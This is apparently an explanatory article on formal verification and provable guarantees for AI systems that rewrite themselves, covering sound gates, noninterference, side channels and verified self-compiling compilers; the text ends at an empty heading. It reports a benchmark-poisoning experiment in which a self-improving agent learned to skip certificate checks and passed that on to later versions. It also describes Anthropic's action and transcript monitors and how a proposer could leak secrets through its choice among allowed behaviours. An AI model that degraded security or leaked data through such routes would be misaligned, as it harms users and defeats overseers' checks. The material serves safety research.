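# Provable guarantees for AI systems that rewrite themselves: specifications, verified code changes and mathematically defined interfaces

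## Programs, specifications, proofs and self-rewriting systems

Formal verification is the branch of computer science in which people prove, in a form a computer can check, that a program does what it should. Engineers use it for compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code, where mistakes can have serious consequences. In most of this work, the program doesn't change after the proof is written, so the proof continues to apply. But when an AI system rewrites its own code or retrains its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), a proof about one version may not hold for the next. It is an open question whether proofs can provide guarantees that last through such changes. Compiler engineers, logicians and AI safety researchers have worked on parts of this question, and some of them doubt that useful guarantees are achievable.

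### A sorting routine and what it must do

A program determines what a computer does with each input. For example, a sorting program given 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. Proving that a program works requires a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. A natural first attempt at a specification for sorting is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it.

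For a sorting program, the specification "the output is in order" is too weak. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A valid proof could therefore show that this program is correct. Requiring the output to have the same length and the same set of distinct values as the input is still not enough, because a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The specification should instead require that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, so that every number occurs exactly as often in both. For plain numbers this is sufficient, because each input then has exactly one acceptable output.

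The repaired specification is still incomplete. It should also require the program to finish, since a program that runs forever never returns a wrong list. It doesn't limit time or memory, or forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to someone else's server. Whoever writes the specification has to think of these requirements. That is fairly easy for sorting, because everyone agrees on what sorting is. It is much harder to work out which properties could even be written down for an AI system that keeps changing.

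### Tests cover some cases, proofs cover all cases in the model

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it, which means running it on some inputs and checking the results. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A routine that fails only when the list contains one particular number will pass almost every random test.

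A proof can cover all the lists at once. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place among those it has already handled. If a list is in order, then inserting a new number just before the first larger one (or at the end, if there is none) keeps the list in order and adds only that number. The routine is right for the empty list, which is in order and is a rearrangement of itself. If it is right for every list of *n* numbers, then it is right for every list of *n* + 1, because it sorts *n* of them correctly and inserts the one that remains. So, by what mathematicians call induction, it is right for lists of length 0, hence 1, hence 2, and so on.

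A proof that covers "all cases" covers all cases in the model, and the model can be wrong about the machine. A proof might treat numbers as ordinary integers, which have no size limit. Real hardware often stores them in 32 bits, where a sum that is too large can wrap round to a negative number. A sorting routine that adds two positions to find the middle of a very long list can then crash, even though the theorem about ordinary integers is true. Formal verification therefore means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a program meets its specification in every case the model covers.

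Finding such a proof can be hard. Someone had to notice that the argument for insertion sort needs the helper fact, and a large program may need thousands of such facts, many of them far from obvious. Checking a proof is easier. A formal proof is a long series of small steps, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. A small program called a proof checker can confirm each step without insight or guesswork, although longer proofs take longer to check. Similarly, finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check them is quick.

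The origin of a proof therefore does not matter, because the checker rejects any invalid step. The proof could come from a hostile contractor or from a language model that often makes things up. People still have to rely on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checker, the axioms, the specification and the model of the hardware. Checkers have had bugs, and the fault in the empty-list program was in its specification, where no checker could have caught it.

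### Versions, a proposer and a gate

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, an October 2026 survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, instead defines it by which part of the system changes. Ordinary machine learning improves how a system performs its tasks, under learning rules that people fixed beforehand. In recursive self-improvement, the system also revises those learning rules, and then revises and reuses the mechanism by which it revises them. People may still approve each change, so a system that reworked its own improvement mechanism with human approval at every step would satisfy the survey's definition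 but not Anthropic's.

The survey's definition is more useful for questions about proof, because whether a theorem still holds depends on what changes, not on who approved the change. Pu and colleagues divide each cycle into four stages: diagnose a weakness, propose a revision, evaluate it, and put it into effect. This cycle can be written in simple notation.

The first version of a system is p₀, the next is p₁, and so on. Each later version is the successor of the one before it and is produced wholly or partly by it. At each step, a proposer suggests a candidate, *q*. The proposer may be the current version pₙ, another AI system, a person, or some mixture of these. A gate then accepts or rejects *q* before it takes effect. If the gate accepts *q*, pₙ₊₁ = *q*. If it rejects *q*, pₙ₊₁ = pₙ. S is a property that every version is meant to have, and S(pₙ) means that pₙ has it.

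A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that lacks S, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that has S. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

Suppose S(p₀) holds and the gate is sound. Then p₁ satisfies S, because it is either p₀ again or a candidate the gate accepted. By induction, as in the sorting example, so does every later version. S is therefore an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The argument doesn't depend on the proposer, so the conclusion holds however brilliant or malicious the proposer is. However, the argument does assume that the same sound gate is in place at every step.

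The choice of S matters just as much. For sorting, S can fix the output entirely, so any two programs that satisfy it give the same outputs for the same inputs. Replacing insertion sort with merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, therefore makes the program faster without changing its behaviour. For a million numbers in random order, insertion sort needs roughly 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. If an AI system improves in this way, it is clear what S should be. Usually, though, a successor is meant to give different and better answers, so S has to allow new behaviour while still excluding whatever people want to exclude.

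Anthropic runs a small version of this loop with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude is the proposer, and the correctness checks and a speed measurement are the gate. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The possible speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute number. The proposer has become very strong, but the gate checks correctness only with tests, so a rewrite that breaks the code only in an untested case would get through.

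### What exactly changes

"The system changed itself" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in how well proof can deal with them.

A self-rewriting system can change the code around its model, including the prompts, the tools, and the scripts that call the model and act on its answers. Most of this is ordinary software and can be formally verified like any other program. Prompts are an exception because their effect depends on the model that processes them. The system can also change the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and new weights can alter its behaviour without any change to the code. Changing the training procedure affects every later set of weights. Changing the gate removes the assumption on which the induction rested.

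Pu and colleagues describe three variants of a coding agent that tends to submit patches without testing them. In the first, the agent adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting, and its weights don't change. In the second, it revises the rule that selects its training examples to include more corrected cases of missed tests, which affects what later versions learn. In the third, it replaces its procedure for revising that rule, which adjusted the rule directly from counts of failures, with a search over several candidate rules. Only the third variant revises the improvement mechanism itself, as the survey's definition requires, which in the notation above means that the agent has rewritten its proposer.

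In all three variants, the acceptance criteria come from outside the system and stay fixed, so the gate remains in place, but this isn't guaranteed in general. According to the survey, changes to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results, and some designs allow such changes. In the Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the system may rewrite even the part of itself that searches for proofs, once it has proved the rewrite useful.

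A fixed gate also doesn't help if it checks the wrong thing. The survey describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both its own improvement procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. They poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed certificates, which are credentials for encrypted web connections that no outside authority vouches for. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before. They continued to do so even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. If S is "the code it writes verifies certificates", then S failed at one step and later versions inherited the failure, because the benchmark rewarded finished tasks and nobody had made S a condition of acceptance.

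### How far self-improvement has gone by late 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, under human direction. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, and the company released its own figures. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The figure was under 1% in February, and none of the work measured in August was fully autonomous, as 吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. Anthropic concedes that the boundary between collaborating and leading is partly subjective. Anthropic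 also said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and a later securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and credited much of the gain to AI itself, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders cannot retrace that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

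Laboratories accept these systems, and changes to them, on the basis of tests and review, not proofs. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. This is a good result for a filter that takes so little human time, but about two thirds of those bugs would still have got through, so the reviewer is far from a sound gate. Other monitors watch what the agents do. According to 吕, they check every action before it takes effect, and in August they blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second set of monitors checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which roughly the 50 most serious go to a person.

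Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this overstates the real gain in productivity, but all that code still has to be reviewed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given the uncertainties about alignment (whether AI systems reliably do what people intend), developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In principle, a gate that checks proofs would make that oversight easier to maintain as the volume of code grows. People would have to read and agree on the specification S, and a proof checker could handle however much code arrived.

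## Which properties can be specified for a system that keeps changing

A gate can only enforce a property S that someone has stated precisely, and some kinds of property hold up much better than others when the system changes. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who works on formal verification, explains information leaks using an email server that holds many people's inboxes. His example appears in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, part of the 2026 essay series *Structure and Guarantees*, and it can illustrate simpler properties too.

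### Properties of a single run

A run is one complete history of a program, from its starting state through everything it receives, does and sends. Many properties are rules about individual runs. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) represents such a rule as the set of runs it allows. A program satisfies the rule if every run it could produce is in that set.

Functional correctness specifies what results a program must produce. For the email server, it could require that a person's request to list their messages returns every message in their inbox exactly once, and nothing else. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved functional correctness for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and all other programs). They proved that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract description of what the kernel should do.

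An invariant on a run, such as "every stored message belongs to exactly one inbox", constrains every state along the way, not just the results. The proof is an induction like the one over versions, but it goes from step to step within one run. This invariant is much weaker than functional correctness, because a server that never answers anyone also maintains it. Clarkson and Schneider would call it a safety property, because a violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate, since the answer could still come. Proving it takes a different argument, for instance that some count of remaining work keeps falling until the answer goes out.

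Isolation limits what a piece of code can touch. Its best-known form is memory safety, which Chlipala describes in another essay, *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, as a module using only the parts of shared memory it has explicitly received references to. Compilers for languages such as Rust check this automatically. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that seL4 limits what a program can write and how its permissions can change. Isolation is a separate property from correctness. A memory-safe email server can return the wrong messages, and a server that returns the right ones can still overwrite someone's calendar.

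### Noninterference compares several runs

Suppose an employee and his boss use the same server. Noninterference requires that the employee see the same things in any two runs whose inputs differ only in the boss's mail.

A single run can't show whether the order of ten messages in an employee's inbox leaks information about the boss's mail, because that depends on what the order would have been if the boss had received different mail. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule against such leaks a hyperproperty, meaning a rule about the whole set of runs a system could produce. A memory-safe server can still break this rule, because it has legitimate access to both inboxes.

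A limit on average response time is also a hyperproperty. If the mean over all runs must stay below one second, whether a single three-second response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

### Properties of a sequence of versions

"Each version preserves S" means that if pₙ has S, then pₙ₊₁ has S. "Each version is better than the last" needs a measure *m*, such as speed, and requires *m*(pₙ₊₁) > *m*(pₙ). Neither property needs new logical tools. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a rule about several systems can be restated as a rule about one combined system. Each run of the combined system pairs a run of one system with a run of another.

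In practice, "better than the last" is the more awkward requirement, partly because improvement often can't continue forever. Any method that sorts a million numbers by comparing them needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort already needs only about 20 million, so a check that accepts only versions with fewer comparisons will soon have to reject everything. An average can also improve while some users get worse service. Requiring improvement on every input avoids that, but then most pairs of programs can't be ranked, because each is faster on some inputs.

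Improvement doesn't guarantee S either. The coding agent that learned to skip certificate checks was improving at its benchmark tasks. Comparing each version only with its predecessor also allows slow decline. If every version must be at least 99% as accurate as the one before, the hundredth successor may have only 37% of the original accuracy. With a fixed S, every version must meet the same standard. Whether a system can prove that an improvement is real is a separate problem. So is the self-reference in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which models agents that approve successors with goals similar to their own.

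### What survives when details are filled in

Engineers usually turn a specification into running code through a series of descriptions, each more detailed than the one before. A later description refines an earlier one if it allows no behaviour that the earlier one forbids, which means its possible runs are a subset of the earlier description's runs. Engineers deliberately leave choices open in a specification and settle them during refinement.

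Every property of single runs survives refinement, because if all the runs in a set obey a rule, so do all the runs in any subset. This let Sewell and colleagues carry their results about seL4 down to more detailed descriptions of the kernel.

Noninterference can fail when a system is refined. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. Both outputs are possible whatever *h* is, so someone who sees a 1 can't conclude anything about *h* for certain. A system that always outputs *h* is a refinement of this one, because it does nothing the original couldn't have done, but it reveals the secret every time. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* discusses this under its usual name, the "refinement paradox", and adds that "paradox" may be an overstatement.

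Lamport and Schneider (2021) show in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* that whether a rule survives refinement depends on its logical form. A rule of the form "for all runs *a* and *b*, some condition holds" survives, because removing runs only leaves fewer cases to check. A rule of the form "for every run *a* there is a run *b*" may not survive, because the refinement may have removed *b*. In the example, the secret was safe because for every run that output 1 with *h* = 1, there was another that output 1 with *h* = 0. The system that always outputs *h* has no such second run. Removing runs can also break a limit on mean response time. If a server has one path that takes 0.1 seconds and another that takes 1.5, and both count equally, the mean is 0.8 seconds, but an implementation that always takes the slow path breaks a one-second limit.

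This also happens with realistic code. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program whose threads share a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. With an idealised stack, where each operation happens in a single instant, the program does not leak its secret however the threads are scheduled. With a published concurrent stack, the program no longer satisfies noninterference, even though that stack is a correct refinement of the idealised one.

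One remedy is to start with a stronger property, such as observational determinism, which requires that any two runs with the same public starting data look the same to a public observer. Because this rule covers all pairs of runs, it survives refinement. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues likewise chose a form of noninterference that rules out any nondeterminism another user could see, and they proved information-flow security for the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) calls observational determinism conservative because it assumes that the attacker may pick the implementation. That assumption is about right for a self-rewriting system, where the proposer picks the implementation and the gate is supposed to work whoever the proposer is.

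Another remedy is to make refinement stricter. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a refinement that must also preserve the conditions that imply noninterference. A gate that used this definition would have to check more for each change, but the specification could leave more choices open.

Neither remedy helps with details that the specification omits. Lamport and Schneider give the example of a specification that describes characters on a screen and an implementation that draws pixels. The implementation may be secure at the level of characters, while the pixels vary in ways that the characters don't determine.

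### Three leaks in one email server

Chlipala's example starts with a specification that lets the server deliver a list of messages in any order. This allows a useful optimisation, since the server can send messages in the order they are stored on disk. But it also lets the server read the boss's mail and leak it through the order of the employee's messages, even though each list is functionally correct. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode any four letters of the boss's mail in each response.

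Requiring a fixed order, such as newest first with a rule for ties, closes this leak because the order then depends only on the employee's own messages. Determinism alone would not be enough, since a deterministic server could still sort the messages by a formula that uses the boss's mail.

In the second stage, the employee gets the same list whatever is in the boss's inbox, but the list arrives sooner for some inbox contents than for others. The specification leaves out response time, so the repair is to count it as one of the things the employee observes and require noninterference again.

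In the third stage, the answer and the total time are the same, but the server writes to memory on a different schedule. Chlipala imagines a spy who rents space on the same cloud machine and keeps checking what has changed in the shared memory. The processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown show that leaks through shared hardware are a practical concern. Such indirect routes are called side channels, and they also include electrical and magnetic emissions.

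The definition of noninterference stays the same through all three stages, and only the list of observations grows. No theorem can prove that the list is complete, because what an attacker can measure is an empirical question.

Cryptographers have settled on one such list. In *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) log every memory address a program reads or writes and the outcome of every branch, but not the values it reads or writes. A deterministic program is "constant-time" if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same log. This definition doesn't involve measuring time. It assumes that common hardware optimisations, such as caches, depend on addresses and branches and not on stored values, so if the log contains no secrets, the timing shouldn't either. Whether a given processor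 behaves this way must be checked separately, and *Granite* (2026) presents a method for verifying such guarantees between hardware and software.

### A menu of acceptable behaviours

A specification can fix the order of an email server's messages with little loss, but fixing the output of a self-improving compiler would prevent it from improving the code it produces. A compiler translates programs into machine code, and a source program has many correct translations, so the compiler needs the freedom to find faster ones. That freedom is dangerous when the compiler serves many users, because it could arrange one customer's machine code to reveal another customer's source code.

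Chlipala proposes that people define a set of deterministic behaviours, each acceptable by itself, and let the system pick one, as a compromise between a free choice and a fixed answer. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once", as he puts it. For the email server, the set could contain every ordering rule that uses only the employee's own mail, such as sorting by date, sender or size.

The order of the quantifiers matters here. Let *e* be the employee's mail and *b* the boss's mail. The menu requires

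∃*f* ∀*e* ∀*b*: order(*e*, *b*) = *f*(*e*).

The same rule *f* must work for every possible *b*. If the specification allowed a different *f* for each *b*, the server could use the rule "by date" when the boss is planning layoffs and "by sender" otherwise. Each rule ignores the boss's mail, but the server's choice of rule would reveal whether the boss is planning layoffs.

Conoly and colleagues used this idea in their proofs. Their source language lets the compiler decide where in memory to put temporary data. A program reveals those addresses when it uses them, so they must not depend on secrets. The researchers therefore model the compiler's choice as an unknown but fixed function of what the program has already leaked. A program is constant-time if its log depends only on that function and on public values. They proved in the proof assistant Coq that the language's existing Bedrock2 compiler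 preserves this property down to machine code, and they did not have to change the compiler. The result covers only programs that terminate, and it relies on unproven assumptions about the processor.

They also found that a stronger guarantee restricts the compiler more. Suppose a program picks a random number, reads a value from memory, and then prints the number. If the compiler moves the read before the random choice, the number could depend on the address read, which it couldn't in the source program. The stricter of their two compiler specifications forbids this reordering. The looser one permits it but gives guarantees only about the log, so a secret could still influence the printed number unless the log included printed output.

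#### Who writes the menu

Chlipala suggests that the same pattern could apply far beyond compilers, for instance to a system that designs future factories, where we "somehow know" that every option respects human rights. Knowing this is the difficult part. Even for memory addresses, three experts got the set of options wrong in their first version. It didn't record the compiler's earlier choices in the log, so it accidentally guaranteed that two allocations in a row, with no leak between them, would get the same address.

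For most software, people don't agree on what correct behavior would be. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, uses the PDF format as its example in *Specifications Don't Exist*. PDF has a maintained standard and many working readers. But PDF readers try to open as many files as possible, so each one repairs faulty documents in its own way, and nobody can say whether most of the files in a large collection are good or bad. After several years of work, Galois had a formal specification that didn't match real PDF readers or settle what they should do. In its experience, formal specifications work well for compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which have clear boundaries and requirements that stay stable as the system evolves. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify these kinds of software and then get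 stuck.

This list of properties looks practical for a self-improving compiler. For factories, it is closer to a restatement of the problem, because most of the work is in defining which factories are acceptable.

#### One choice or one per version

The promise of a single surprise is weaker for a system that rewrites itself, because the system can choose again with every version. Suppose the menu has 1,024 ordering rules, and the proposer can read everyone's mail when it writes the next version. Every version uses one fixed rule that ignores the boss's mail, so every version passes the gate. But the choice of rule can itself reveal ten bits of the boss's mail. Over a thousand versions, an employee whose inbox is varied enough to show which rule is in use could learn 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters.

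Noninterference for the whole sequence would prevent this. It requires that two histories that differ only in secrets lead to the same versions. This fits the technical form of Chlipala's proposal, in which each run of the compiler chooses one behaviour and only non-secret data may influence the choice. A proposer that never sees users' mail meets the condition automatically, but a system that learns from its users' mail does not, and learning from use is one of the main ways people want AI systems to improve.

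Repeated choices can also cause harm even when no secrets are involved. Driving on the left and driving on the right are each safe, so a menu for self-driving cars could include both. If a new version switches sides while older versions are still on the road, cars will crash, although each version made an acceptable choice. The menu therefore also has to cover transitions between versions and mixtures of versions.

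Finally, people will want to change the specification itself. Chlipala expects that specifications will outlast code, and that when a new security concern appears, organisations will regenerate all their software to address it. This is a reasonable answer to incomplete lists of side channels, although it can't recover secrets that have already leaked. The induction also has to start again, because a proof that every version so far satisfied S doesn't show that the current one satisfies a stricter specification S′.

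### Does almost any specification rule out a takeover?

Chlipala argues that even a crude specification gives some protection, which would be very useful given how easy it is to leave something out. Attackers often take over a system by sending it an input that tricks it into running code of their choice. There are many ways to do this, and new ones keep appearing, but he argues that a specification doesn't have to list them all.

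Consider a service that adds positive numbers, with a proof that it only ever outputs positive numbers. Suppose some input let an attacker run arbitrary code on it. The attacker could then upload a program that outputs zero. But the proof shows that no input leads to a zero, so there can be no such input. The argument has three premises:

1. The specification forbids some behaviour that a program on this machine could produce.
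2. An attacker who could inject code could make the system produce that behaviour.
3. The proof covers every execution, including those that hostile inputs cause.

If all three hold, the conclusion follows, and nobody had to mention code injection.

The premise that something is forbidden is easy to satisfy. Even "outputs only positive numbers", which is about as weak as a useful specification gets, satisfies it. Chlipala concedes that a superintelligent system might be given so much latitude that no concise specification captures its whole task, but he thinks any useful specification would still exclude something.

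The premise about what injected code could do is more questionable. It holds for an attacker who gains full control, but many attackers gain only partial control. An attacker who changes the answer to 2 + 3 from 5 to 7 corrupts the service without violating the specification. A specification that requires the exact sum would exclude this attack, so stronger specifications do protect against more attacks.

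A specification can also hold while an attacker's code runs freely. If a verified filter replaces any output below 1 with 1, the theorem about positive numbers is true whatever code runs behind the filter, including code that an attacker has injected. That code could copy files or send out secrets encoded as positive numbers. This matters for AI because putting a checked filter around an unchecked model is an obvious design. The filter can guarantee S, but the proof no longer shows that the attacker isn't in control of the model inside. Similarly, if text manipulates a language model into following an attacker's instructions, a verified filter can keep the results within S, but the attacker may still get anything that S permits.

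A proof covers every possible execution only within its model of the system. If a theorem about an adding service assumes unbounded integers but the service uses signed 32-bit integers, an attacker can ask for 2,000,000,000 + 2,000,000,000 and get −294,967,296.

Attacks can also target layers below the one the proof describes. Klein and colleagues' 2009 proof for seL4 assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct, so it did not cover attacks that exploit compiler bugs or hardware faults. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed some of these assumptions by proving that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C program.

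The choice of model can make the argument circular. If the model treats the program's code as fixed text that no input can alter, it excludes code injection by assumption, however badly the program handles its inputs. To show that the program prevents code injection, the proof has to extend down to a level where instructions and data share the same memory, so that data can overwrite instructions.

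A model that includes an attacker can make that attacker very general. In a mailing-list exchange with Abhishek (2018), Klein explained that the seL4 model makes minimal or no assumptions about what user programs do. It treats their actions as free choices, and the kernel's guarantees must hold for all of them. Allowing free choice in the system's surroundings makes a theorem stronger, but the email server could leak because the system itself was allowed free choice.

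Even where the argument works, a specification that keeps attackers out may be far too weak for a gate. A self-rewriting system is designed to run new code each time it accepts a version, which would count as an attack on an ordinary server. If S requires only positive outputs, the gate will accept a successor to the adding service that returns 1 for every input.

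## Compilers that compile themselves and keep their proof

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, which lets them use the current version to turn the next version's source code into machine code. Compilers are therefore an old and well-understood example of programs that help produce their own successors. They also provide the clearest example of a mathematical guarantee passing from one version to the next.

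One reason is that a compiler is unusually easy to specify, because each source program already determines what its translation should do.

### What a verified compiler guarantees

The basic correctness theorem is that any machine code the compiler produces for a source program *s* behaves as *s* does. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives a precise version for CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C.

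The theorem allows the compiler to reject a program with an error. Like a sound gate, a compiler could therefore satisfy the theorem by rejecting everything, so users need ordinary testing to find out whether it accepts the programs they need.

For the machine code to behave as *s* does, Leroy requires that if *s* can't go wrong, every behaviour of the machine code is one that *s* allows. This is refinement, restricted to programs without undefined operations. Requiring exactly the same possible behaviours would be too strict. C sometimes leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and the compiler picks one order, so the machine code has fewer possible behaviours than the source. A compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses. If that division was by zero, the source program goes wrong and the machine code doesn't. A behaviour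 here consists of a program's inputs and outputs and how it ends, if it ends. It doesn't include running time or memory use, so the compiler is free to improve both.

Leroy proves the theorem through its reverse, that every behaviour of the source program also occurs in the machine code. The reverse is easier to prove because the proof can follow the source program's execution step by step. Leroy separately proves that the machine code is deterministic, so it has only one behaviour in a given environment. That behaviour must therefore be one the source program allows.

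### The induction over versions

Let cₙ be the compiler now running, as machine code, and let cₙ(*s*) be the machine code it produces from a program *s*. If sₙ₊₁ is the source code of the next compiler, then building the next version means computing cₙ₊₁ = cₙ(sₙ₊₁). The induction needs two premises:

- The running compiler is correct. For every program *s* it accepts, cₙ(*s*) behaves as *s* does.
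- The new source is correct. If sₙ₊₁ runs exactly as written, it translates every program it accepts into machine code that behaves as that program does.

The running compiler cₙ is correct, so cₙ₊₁ behaves as its source sₙ₊₁ does. That source is also correct, so cₙ₊₁ translates programs correctly, and the argument can be repeated with cₙ₊₁ in place of cₙ.

Neither premise is enough alone. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into faulty machine code, and a malicious one can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984. Even a correct compiler will produce a faulty successor if the successor's source code is wrong.

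The premises also differ in how much proof work they require. Once one running compiler is correct, induction shows that each later one is correct too, but the source needs a new correctness proof whenever somebody changes it. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* describes the case that requires the least work, in which a compiler repeatedly compiles itself and a single theorem, applied to the compiler's own code, covers any number of rounds.

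The induction also needs a first running compiler, c₀, as its base case, and c₀ must be correct as machine code, not only on paper.

### CompCert and the missing first step

Leroy wrote most of CompCert as functions in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and proved the theorem about those functions. Coq then converts them into an OCaml program, which the ordinary OCaml compiler turns into machine code. Neither conversion has a proof, so the theorem doesn't fully cover the executable. CompCert can't close this gap by compiling itself, because it compiles C and its own code is in other languages.

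CompCert is very reliable in practice. Yang and colleagues tested compilers systematically in 2011 and found flaws in everything except the verified part of CompCert (recounted in Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019, *The verified CakeML compiler backend*). Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found that errors could still enter through the mathematical models of C and the target machine, and through the way CompCert calls outside algorithms that have no proof.

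Fiat Cryptography, a project of Chlipala's that generates cryptographic code, comes closer to compiling itself. Its compiler is a Rocq program that translates a subset of Rocq's own language, but that subset is too small to express the compiler, so it cannot compile itself either.

CertiRocq may eventually remove the obstacle. It is a compiler for Rocq's language, written in that language, and it can output C code that CompCert accepts. In principle, it could translate the Rocq parts of CompCert into C for CompCert to compile. A version of CertiRocq has already compiled itself, but so far its developers have verified large parts of it rather than all of it.

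### How CakeML compiled itself

CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, with a verified compiler. In January 2014, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML*, reported what they believed was the first case of a formally verified compiler compiling itself. They worked inside HOL4, a proof assistant, in four steps:

1. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function, compile, and proved that its output behaves as its input does.
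2. A tool converted this definition into CakeML source code, together with a proof that the source code computes the same function.
3. HOL4 evaluated compile on that source code by logical inference. It can prove that 3! = 6 in the same way, by applying the definition of the factorial one step at a time. The result was a theorem of the form compile(source) = code, with the actual code written out.
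4. They applied the correctness theorem from step 1 to this result. It follows that the code behaves as the source does, so the code also computes compile.

This provides the missing first step. The proof assistant produces c₀ and proves each step of the compilation, so nobody has to trust an existing compiler.

In 2014 the compiler compiled itself only as far as an intermediate code, and a separately verified translation turned that code into machine code. Tan and colleagues rebuilt the compiler so that it compiled itself all the way to machine code. Their version used 12 intermediate languages, produced code for five kinds of processor and came with about 100,000 lines of proof.

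Self-compilation was slow. Step 2 took about 9 hours and step 3 took 24 to 30, even though the team ran parts in parallel. They also did one slow task, choosing which values to keep in the processor's registers, outside the prover and had the prover check the answer. Proof assistants have since become faster at this kind of work. *Fast Evaluation in HOL* (Myreen, 2024) describes a method that sped up some evaluations by several orders of magnitude.

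#### What the theorem leaves open

CakeML's theorem guarantees that a compiled program either behaves exactly as its source does, or does so up to some point and then stops with an out-of-memory error. The theorem allows this error because CakeML programs can use numbers and lists of any size, while real machines have finite memory. Tan and colleagues admit that a useless compiler, whose programs all run out of memory immediately, would also satisfy the theorem. A few test runs show that CakeML is not such a compiler. Later work, described in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021), lets programmers rule out the error for particular programs by proving limits on their memory use.

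Tan and colleagues applied their correctness theorem only once, which leaves a gap that matters more for self-improvement. They proved that the machine-code compiler produces the same output as the mathematical function, but not that this output behaves correctly when saved to a file and run as a program. The output passes through a small piece of unverified assembly code and a linker, the tool that joins pieces of code into one runnable file, and they had no mathematical model of linking. The 2014 version didn't have this problem because it compiled and ran each piece of code inside one verified process.

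The formal proof of the 2019 compiler covers only the first round of self-compilation, although the induction on paper covers any number of rounds. The remaining obstacles are files and linkers, which are tedious to model but well understood. An AI system that installs its own successor would depend on similar file handling and linking.

#### Current state

The CakeML project is still active. Its website describes a compiler with eight intermediate languages and six target architectures, and offers self-compiled copies for download. According to Myreen, the code it generates runs at speeds in the same range as code from established ML compilers. One target is Silver, a small processor that the project also verified, so for some programs the proof extends from the specification down to the processor's hardware description. Other researchers build on the compiler. For example, *Brack* (2026)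 presents a verified compiler from Scheme to CakeML.

### Code that overwrites itself while running

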